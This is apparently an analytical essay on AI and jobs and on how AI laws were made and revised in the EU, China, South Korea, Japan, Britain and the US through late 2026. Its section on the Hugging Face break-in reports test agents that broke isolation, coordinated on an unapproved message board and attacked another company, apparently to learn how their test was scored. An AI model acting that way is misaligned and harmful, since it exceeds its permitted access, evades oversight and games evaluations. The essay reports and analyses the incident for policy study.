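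In Russia the concessions failed. During the revolution of 1905, which broke out amid a losing war with Japan, Tsar Nicholas II promised an elected parliament. In 1907, with the danger past, he dissolved it and changed the election law to produce a more obedient one. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people have reason to doubt a frightened elite will keep its promises once the unrest ends. Extending the vote is more convincing than promising better policy because it is harder to reverse. Britain's reformed Parliament lasted, but the Tsar took back much of his concession, and by 1917, during a far bigger war, he had few defenders.

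Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen (2015) found that disturbances among former serfs in Russia increased sharply for a time after the emancipation reform of 1861. Landowners had shaped the terms and a weak state applied them badly, so the peasants got much less than they had expected. A government that promises generous help to workers displaced by AI and then fails to deliver it could face a similar reaction.

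### Work, protest and AI since 2022

The early evidence on AI and jobs is mixed. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported on payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. High interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain some of the decline among young workers, though the researchers tried to allow for such shocks.

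Other studies from 2025 found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects of AI chatbots on pay or hours of more than about 2 per cent. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. These findings are compatible with a larger effect on young people starting out in a few occupations, because they are a small part of the workforce.

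These studies are already old given how quickly AI is changing, and employment figures may miss its early effects. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where robots move the goods while people continue to pick and pack. Everyone keeps a job, but hours, pace and pay may all get worse. The effect of threshing machines was easier to detect because they took away farm workers' threshing work every winter.

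So far, workers' best-organised protests over AI and automation have been strikes. American film and television writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI in scripts. Dockworkers on the American east and gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation, and their new contract, ratified in early 2025, restricted fully automated equipment. Both unions won binding rules within months, whereas factory children waited decades for enforced rules. These were strong unions whose members could shut down an industry, but young graduates who never get a first job have no employer to strike against.

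AI's effect on voting is harder to judge. Exposed workers could turn to several kinds of party, and the radical right, which gained votes from the spread of robots and imports, has so far mostly welcomed AI in parliament. Researchers also need several elections and detailed local figures to separate AI's effect from other influences on voting. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson didn't publish their main study of the job losses until 2013. The study of polarisation came out in 2020, after the voters it described had helped to change the government.

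## How AI rules have been made and revised outside the United States

Governments have regulated AI without waiting for studies of its effects on jobs and votes. Since 2021 the European Union, China, South Korea and Japan have written wide-ranging AI rules, while Britain decided to rely on its existing regulators for the time being. Comparisons between countries can't cleanly separate causes, but these cases show how long AI rules took to make and what happened when governments tried to correct them.

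| Rule | Proposal | Adoption | In force | First revision or major addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024, applying in stages | Revision proposed November 2025, in force July 2026 |
| China: interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | Separate labelling rules, in force September 2025 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | First bill July 2020, new bills from mid-2024 | December 2024 | January 2026 | Amended December 2025 |
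| Japan: AI Promotion Act | February 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025, fully from September | First national plan under the act, December 2025 |
| UK: white paper, with no general AI law | March 2023 | February 2024 | Regulators use existing powers | Binding rules promised July 2024 |

Japan was the fastest, with its act coming into force 96 days after the cabinet approved the bill, compared with 126 days for China's measures and about 39 months for the EU's AI Act. The Japanese government had lost its majority in the lower house the previous October, so it needed opposition votes. But the act requires very little. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, and companies are expected to cooperate with the government but face no penalties if they don't. The EU's act has 113 articles, and a company that breaks one of its bans can face a fine of up to 7 per cent of its worldwide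 turnover.

South Korea's first AI bill, introduced in July 2020, had not passed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024 and all pending bills lapsed. Members of the newly elected Assembly introduced others within weeks. They passed a merged version that December despite a constitutional crisis, twelve days after impeaching the president for declaring martial law. The law came into force in January 2026, 66 months after the first bill but only about 20 months after the new Assembly's first bills.

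### A law overtaken while it was being written

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. A model that can write poems, code or legal letters has no single purpose, and the draft did not define general-purpose AI. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes how negotiators struggled with this gap until their final weeks in December 2023. By then the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, had agreed to add a chapter on general-purpose models.

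The EU's slowness had an accidental benefit. Because the bill was still open, negotiators could add provisions on large language models. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft within a year, the law would have contained nothing about them, and the EU would have had to start again.

The duties on general-purpose models were added late but have applied since August 2025, and developers can follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted in about ten months. The high-risk duties, the law's original core, have been in the text since 2021 but still do not apply. They depend on technical standards, which turn a general requirement, such as adequate accuracy, into something an engineer can test. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law.

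The Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies for these documents in May 2023, before the law was agreed. According to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service has kept up to date, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, which is longer than the EU took to pass the act.

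### The revision of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the act through a bill known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The main changes, as set out in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), were these:

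- High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, moved from August 2026 to December 2027.
- High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.
- AI in machinery moved out of the act's main regime and into the EU's machinery rules, which the Commission must update by August 2028.
- From 2 December 2026 the act bans "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

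The revision took about seven months from proposal to final approval and eight to entry into force, compared with 39 for the original law. It was a much smaller task because it amended a law whose structure was already settled. It also had a deadline in August, when companies would have faced the old duties without the standards they needed to meet them, so nearly everyone preferred some deal to none. Most bills have no such deadline, and veto players who prefer the current law can wait.

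The Commission put the delay and the disputed changes in one bill, so legislators had to decide on all of them under the same time pressure. Laura Caroli, who worked on the original act for Parliament, saw a risk in this. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, published on the day of the proposal, Caroli (2025) pointed out that the Commission could have postponed the dates in a separate short bill within a couple of months, leaving more time to debate everything else. The EU had postponed its sustainability reporting rules this way that spring, in about seven weeks.

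Under the new dates, the act's main high-risk duties will apply 40 months after it came into force, instead of 24 as first planned. The EU will have spent about as long implementing these rules as it spent deciding on them, and the total lag from proposal to application will be more than six and a half years.

A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights groups, warns that this gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption may matter less for software that developers rebuild every few months than for a machine that a factory keeps for fifteen years. For systems that public authorities use, the transition ends in August 2030.

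### Learning, lobbying or late standards?

The official explanation for the delay is mainly a failure to prepare. According to the regulation, late standards and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance costlier than expected. Caroli thinks the second cause deserves more attention. Standards are voluntary, and companies can prove compliance in other ways, but the law cannot work without someone in each country to enforce it. The governments that voted for the delay in the Council were therefore partly responsible for making it necessary.

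Rights groups put more weight on lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with what companies and trade associations had asked for. It also reports that the digital industry's annual EU lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Comparing the final text with the industry's requests shows how much of what it wanted was kept.

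| Subject | What industry groups or companies wanted | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | At least 12 months after standards appear | 6 or 12 months after standards or other tools are ready, with final dates of December 2027 and August 2028 | Those final dates, whether or not standards are ready |
| Public register of systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk | Abolish it | Abolish it | Kept, with less information |
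| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allow it for all AI systems | Allowed | Allowed where strictly necessary |
| AI in machinery | Leave it to product-safety law | No such change | Moved to the machinery rules |

A match between a demand and a law does not prove that one caused the other. The Commission could have concluded independently that companies can't follow standards that don't exist. But missing standards do not explain the attempt to abolish the register, which, as Caroli notes, required only nine pieces of basic information per entry, or why machinery was treated differently from toys and lifts. EDRi attributes that difference to pressure from industry and the German government. EDRi campaigned against the bill, so its account is partisan, but it is consistent with the fact that the machinery change was added to the Commission's proposal during the negotiations.

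According to the Polish research institute PISM, American criticism of EU digital rules, backed by threats of high tariffs, also reinforced the Commission's wider push for deregulation.

The revision involved limited policy learning. The Commission received 513 responses to a four-week call for evidence and 106 from a panel of smaller firms. It learned that its timetable was unrealistic and came to think that some compliance costs would be higher than it had estimated in 2021. But nobody had yet complied with the high-risk duties, so there was no evidence about whether they protected people. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that smaller firms had mostly asked for guidance and support tools instead of changes to the law.

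The nudifier ban is the best example of learning from events. It was not in the November proposal. Around the New Year, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and the images caused an international scandal. By late February EU governments were commenting on a Spanish proposal for a ban. In the comments published by the Council of the European Union (2026), Belgium supported the proposal's aim but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the bill. The final ban covers apps designed to make such images, as well as general systems that predictably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The EU went from scandal to an applicable ban in about eleven months, largely because a suitable bill was already moving through Parliament.

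In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the AI Act too demanding, praises the ban and wishes the rest of the revision were like it. She argues that the delay does not fix the faults in the act's design. One set of standards has to suit hospitals, schools and the police, too few organisations are qualified to certify products under several laws at once, and only a few frontier developers can say with confidence whether a model has crossed the act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Raposo's criticism comes from nearly the opposite political direction to EDRi's, but both conclude that the delay leaves companies as uncertain about the law as before.

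So the delay seems to have come mostly from a failure to prepare. The ban looks like policy learning. The machinery change and the attack on the register look more like the result of lobbying, or at least of the Commission giving more weight to competitiveness. The extra sixteen months will help only if the standards and authorities are ready when they end, and by October 2026 the EU had published one standard.

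### What the EU gave up for speed

Before drafting the original act, the European Commission consulted on a white paper for nearly four months and received more than 1,200 responses. It later published a full impact assessment comparing several options. It made no separate impact assessment for the revision, arguing in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) that the amendments were "technical in nature". Caroli rejects that description because some of the amendments reopened compromises that had taken months to negotiate. Niestadt describes the consultations on the revision as "quite brief".

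Without the assessment, legislators had an estimate of what the proposal would save companies, but nobody had estimated the harm that people might suffer during the extra months without the high-risk rules. The Commission estimated that companies would save up to about €430 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this, €223 million, came from removing companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Parliament and the Council instead kept a weaker duty on companies, so the actual saving is presumably smaller, though nobody has published a comparable figure for the final law.

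Parliament still corrected some of the proposal's flaws. Together with the Council, it kept the register and replaced the floating start dates with fixed ones. Caroli had pointed out that under the floating dates, a company could gain time by helping to delay the standards. The fixed dates removed that incentive but also meant that the rules could not begin earlier.

EDRi objects that even the nudifier ban took the wrong route, since the act already provides for regular reviews of its list of banned practices. A review would have allowed more scrutiny, but the Commission would then have had to propose another bill, and the apps would have stayed legal under the act in the meantime. The quicker route seems justified in this case, despite the reduced scrutiny. EDRi's larger worry is that any majority could use the same route to remove a protection.

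### China's quick measures and slow law

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. It took comments for a month and issued the final measures with six other agencies in July. They took effect on 15 August. Ministries can issue such measures without a vote in the legislature, and the regulator could build on rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media it had written in the previous two years.

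China's draft AI rules changed considerably after a month of comments. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could have done. The final version instead calls for effective measures to improve the data. The regulator also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and it exempted systems that are not offered to the public. Chinese companies and scholars could evidently get unworkable technical duties removed but not political ones, and AI services must still uphold "core socialist values". A short consultation may be enough to identify technically impossible requirements, but this one gave no real say to people who objected to the purpose of the rules.

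China also applied its rules before it had written the detailed tests. A technical document of February 2024, six months after the measures came into force, specified how companies should sample their training data and how many test questions they should put to a model. European companies would probably object to duties whose tests did not yet exist, and might win in court. China's regulator could work out the details with companies as it went along.

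China's later AI rules have taken longer. Its rules on labelling AI-generated content took about a year from draft to taking effect, three times as long as the 2023 measures. A general AI law, the closest equivalent to the EU's act, is taking even longer. China's cabinet put one on its legislative plan in 2023 but left it out of the plan for 2025. The news site ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Comparing China's four months with the EU's 39 therefore means comparing a ministry's measures on one kind of service with a general law. China produced those measures very quickly, but it is behind the EU, South Korea and Japan on a general law.

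### Britain without a law

In March 2023, Britain's Conservative government chose to have existing regulators apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, under their own powers. It confirmed this approach in February 2024. Labour won the election that July and within days changed the government's stated policy, promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

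Doing without a law also let Britain set up an AI Safety Institute quickly. Ministers created it in November 2023, only months after deciding they needed one, and it was soon testing advanced models. The institute had no legal power to demand a model or stop its release, so although Britain became good at noticing problems, it still depended on developers to correct them.

### Settings, instruments and goals

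Most of the changes in these five records are what Peter Hall would call changes of settings. The EU moved dates, shortened a form and extended the simpler paperwork for small firms to somewhat larger ones. South Korea's science ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year of the country's AI act. China softened its wording on training data. Hall found that officials usually make such adjustments with little outside pressure. But the EU's dates were written into a statute, so changing them required the approval of Parliament and the Council, which gave lobbyists something to bargain over.

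Governments changed their policy instruments less often. The EU added a code of practice for general-purpose models when its system of classifying AI by intended use did not fit them. It also put machinery under a different law, while officially keeping the same purpose. China began to require labels. The nudifier ban is hard to classify because it uses an existing tool, the list of banned practices, against a harm the list had not covered.

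None of the five governments has clearly changed its goals. Officially, the EU's revision keeps the same level of protection, and it also lengthened the list of bans, which would be unlikely if the EU had given up on protection. Critics who believe that competitiveness now comes first can point to the delays, and they may be right, but one revision is too little evidence to tell. Agreement in Parliament does seem to have weakened. It passed the original act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the revision by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). A European election took place between the two votes, but Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission that proposed both laws, so a change of government cannot be the whole explanation.

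Britain came closest to changing its goals. In February 2025 the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus from bias and free speech to crime and national security. The governing party had promised stricter rules seven months earlier, but made this change after a new American administration had made clear that it disliked AI regulation.

### What five cases can show

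Five cases are too few to say whether democracy, federalism or coalition government slows AI policy. Their ranking by speed also depends on the starting date, as in South Korea, or the kind of rule, as in China. Nor are the cases independent. South Korea's special duties for "high-impact" AI resemble the EU's for high-risk systems, and its drafters had access to the EU's text. If the EU's approach proves to be a mistake, it will affect both cases.

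The cases can rule out some general claims. Japan showed that a democracy can legislate on AI in a few months. But deciding quickly does not guarantee quick protection, and a law passed earlier may still take effect later. The EU adopted its act six months before South Korea did, yet the EU's main duties are due to start almost two years after South Korea's.

No one has yet measured whether any of these rules reduced harm. Better evidence could come from the EU, where 27 countries are setting up authorities under the same act at different speeds. Researchers who start recording complaints and accidents now could later compare countries whose inspectors were ready in December 2027 with those whose inspectors were not.

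## AI policy in the United States since 2023

Most of the leading AI developers are American, but the United States has no general law on AI. Presidents have made federal AI policy by executive order, which takes only a signature. An order mainly directs the government's own staff, and can bind companies only where an existing law allows it. It lasts until a president revokes it. Several states have passed their own AI laws, which federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override.

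### What Biden set up and Trump revoked

President Biden signed an order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make developers report to the government (Federal Register, 2023). Anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to describe the work, the model's security and the results of safety tests. The threshold was provisional, and the Commerce Department was supposed to update it regularly. The order also gave NIST, the federal standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for testing. Within days the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do much of this work.

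President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, as the Republican platform had promised the previous July. A new order three days later (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". The revocation came before the review, so it can't have been based on its findings.

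| Part of the 2023 order | What happened under Trump | Learning or reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports from developers | Ended before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent rule | Reversal |
| NIST's testing guidelines | Remained available for voluntary use | Neither, since they largely survived |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Rewritten in April 2025, keeping chief AI officers and checks on "high-impact" uses | Mostly reversal of emphasis, perhaps some learning |
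| Government testing centre | Kept, with a new name and a new stated purpose | Survival, with some reversal |

The compulsory reports are the clearest reversal. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule only in September 2024, so officials had almost no experience of how it worked. The rules for agencies are harder to judge. Officials had used the old versions for about a year and may have found some of the paperwork useless, but the new order had already set the direction of the changes.

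The testing centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but NIST (2025) said the centre would stay where it was and remain the industry's main contact for testing. Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation and speed. Both can be right, because the government changed the centre's stated purpose but kept a body that could test models.

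On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, and by October CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A change of staff may matter more than the new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would leave for the White House. The government would keep their knowledge, but their departure would probably affect a centre this small. Karen Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the FDA's $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs.

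### The same president changes course

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this alarmed federal officials and led the White House to reverse its position. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) notes that the administration had spent months dismissing such national security risks.

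Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The change of heart reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports. The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is much weaker:

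- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified set of tests.
- Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.
- Nothing in that part of the order may be used to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

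This is the best example of policy learning by the US federal government. New evidence contradicted what officials had been saying, and the policy changed about two months later, with no election in between. The studies of close elections suggest that defeating an incumbent helps on average, but in this case the incumbent changed the policy himself.

Some of this learning only made up for an earlier loss. The 2023 order had required developers to report the results of any tests of their models' ability to find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them, the ability that caused the alarm in 2026. If that requirement had survived, officials might have seen the problem coming. They might have heard about it anyway, since Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024 to let the centre test their models. Either way, the government went more than sixteen months without a formal reporting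 system and then built a voluntary one.

The White House has since gone further, still without a law. On 29 September it announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In October it set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

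It is hard to tell how voluntary these arrangements are. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Kornbluh describes the testing as voluntary, secret and not rigorous enough. A company that sells to the government and fears its anger may treat a request as an order. If the tests are secret, outsiders cannot check how good they are, and a later president could drop them without telling anyone.

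### From a veto in California to audits in Illinois

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, report incidents within 72 hours and hire an auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for advice.

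The experts' report appeared in June 2025. Three weeks later Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, revised a more modest one based on the report's advice. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the report's approach as "trust, but verify". Newsom signed the revised bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but it has no audit or shutdown requirements.

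| Law or bill | Outcome | In force | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | Yearly, from 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | January 2027 | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | January 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble SB 53 before signing it, but the final version kept the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents that was in the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed. Illinois's law also began with published safety plans, then added the vetoed bill's requirement for yearly audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require them. Just under two years after the veto, two other states had restored parts of the bill.

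California may now do the same. According to Kornbluh, a second expert report for Newsom proposes requiring developers to prove that they can shut a model down, letting the state order a shutdown, and having licensed auditors continuously monitor the largest developers. Newsom may have changed his mind because of what models did in 2026, but he is also a potential presidential candidate in 2028, and voters have grown more worried about AI.

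Between the veto and SB 53, California learned from argument and expert advice, since no such law had yet been tried. The other states had little more evidence to use. Hochul signed New York's law before SB 53 came into force, and Illinois legislated when SB 53 was about six months old. Democrats governed all three states, which is consistent with American laws now spreading largely along party lines. Because the states copied each other, companies at least avoided three unrelated sets of rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety plans.

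Comparing states later may not show which AI law works best, because a handful of companies make nearly all the frontier models and people in every state use the same ones. If an audit required by Illinois makes a model safer, Texans benefit as well, so Texas cannot serve as a comparison. School policies are easier to compare across Brazilian towns or American states because each policy affects different children. Researchers could instead compare AI developers before and after an audit, or large developers with those just below the size threshold, but both methods are weak with so few companies.

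### Attempts to override the states

Companies that don't want to follow different rules in each state have asked Congress for pre-emption, a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried and failed to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill.

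Trump turned to an executive order on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to consider withholding some funds from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on judges agreeing with the administration or states giving in. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days, which suggests that the threat did little to deter her.

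The most serious attempt at a bargain came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it offered federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for pre-empting, for three years, only state laws that specifically regulate model development. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. Bullock called it the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought the harm from the pre-emption as written would outweigh the good from the rest.

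Whether pre-emption helps a country adapt depends on what replaces the state laws. A good federal rule would cover everyone at once, but if the rule were weak, states could not correct it for three years. In that time, METR's measure of AI ability would double about eight times if it kept growing at its recent rate. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general pre-emption, SB 53 was in force, and New York had opened registration for developers.

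### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored.

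| Date in 2026 | What followed | Time since mid-July |
|---|---|---|
| August | METR published its investigation | About 1 month |
| 15–16 September | Members of both parties pressed for votes on AI bills | 2 months |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | 4 months |
| 19 November | Three House members outlined the SAFE AI Act | 4 months |
| By 4 December | Three major bills on frontier AI had published texts | 4½ months |
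| 4 December | None of the three was law | 4½ months |

People who could act without a vote responded first. METR needed only OpenAI's cooperation, and California could sue without a new federal law. The lawsuit, which the Los Angeles Times reported, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court may take years to decide whether that is true.

SB 53 was already in force when the break-in happened, but may not have required OpenAI to report it. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers models that deceive their developers, except in tests designed to provoke deception. A break-in at another company that injured nobody does not fit easily into any of these categories. Legislators wrote these categories more than two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared and still did not foresee this kind of accident.

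Congress wrote bills faster than it voted on them. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their June draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this fast for Congress on any subject. They had written most of the text before the break-in, so it can hardly count as a response to it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The leaders of each chamber decide what it votes on, and they had other priorities before an election. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing for a vote on their own bill in September.

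The three main bills in December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |
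| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | Oversight, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards that models must meet |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest bill. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, and it would make developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people. Most of it would take effect 18 months after becoming law. If Congress passed it by the end of March 2027, that would be in about September 2028, about 26 months after the break-in. During those 18 months, the time horizon of AI agents would double about four times if METR's trend continued.

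That delay might be reasonable. Evaluators who can test frontier models are scarce, and the EU had to postpone rules that were due to begin before its standards were ready. The bill also lets the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, which would give the government some protection while it hires evaluators. This emergency power is for errors with a short *T*, which cannot wait for the rest of the law.

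Mythos had already changed the debate in April, several other alarming incidents followed, and an election was approaching, so the break-in can't be credited with all of this. It did have features that have helped past disasters lead to reform, including an identifiable company at fault and a bill that was already written. But it killed nobody, and no one can say what Congress would have done without it.

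### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to the Associated Press count cited in Carl Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). Shakeel Hashim, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, although voters approved more than 30 measures to restrict data centres.

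Hashim now considers strong legislation much more likely, and expects a bill tougher than the original FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. His early count gave Democrats as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end a Senate debate. But Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president can still veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on those figures Democrats would need another 11 senators and 29 representatives.

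The election therefore changed the majorities in the House and Senate but left the president in place. Under veto-player theory, that could make agreement harder, because the new Congress is further from the president's position than the old one was. But the president's position has also shifted, as his administration revoked reporting duties in 2025 and was demanding outside auditors by the end of 2026. Audits also appear in the Illinois law and in Newsom's expert report, and two of the federal bills rely on independent organisations to test models. Audits look like the most likely area of agreement between Congress and Trump, if there is one.

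The day after the election, the FRONTIER Act was still a joint project of Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden some state laws. A month later, Trahan had a revised version that left stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor. Democrats no longer need to concede as much to pass a bill in the House, but a bill with less Republican support may be harder to get past the Senate and the president.

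No bill's legal status has changed. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses and must start again. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the remaining weeks to pass a weaker law of their own. A law passed by the new majority may not settle the argument with the states. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive even if a federal standard arrives.

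### Party, lobbying or personalities?

The Trump administration changed its mind about AI in about two months, so a government can do this without first losing an election. The testing centre also survived the change of government, which shows that a new government does not necessarily destroy the institutions its predecessor built. But these are single cases, and they cannot show how often governments would behave the same way or why this one did.

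Party affiliation explains much of this record. Trump, a Republican, revoked Biden's order as his platform had promised, and Democratic states passed the state laws. But party explains other events poorly. A Democratic governor vetoed a bill from a Democratic legislature, nearly every Republican senator voted to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws, and Trump's order of June 2026 moved partway back towards the policy he had revoked.

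Lobbying could explain some of the exceptions. Technology companies fought SB 1047, and Trump postponed his order after calls from their leaders. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. But the industry does not always agree, and it has failed to get pre-emption through Congress. A group backed by AI companies lost the only competitive race it entered in the midterms, according to Hashim. Legislators may now fear such groups less, though one race is a small sample.

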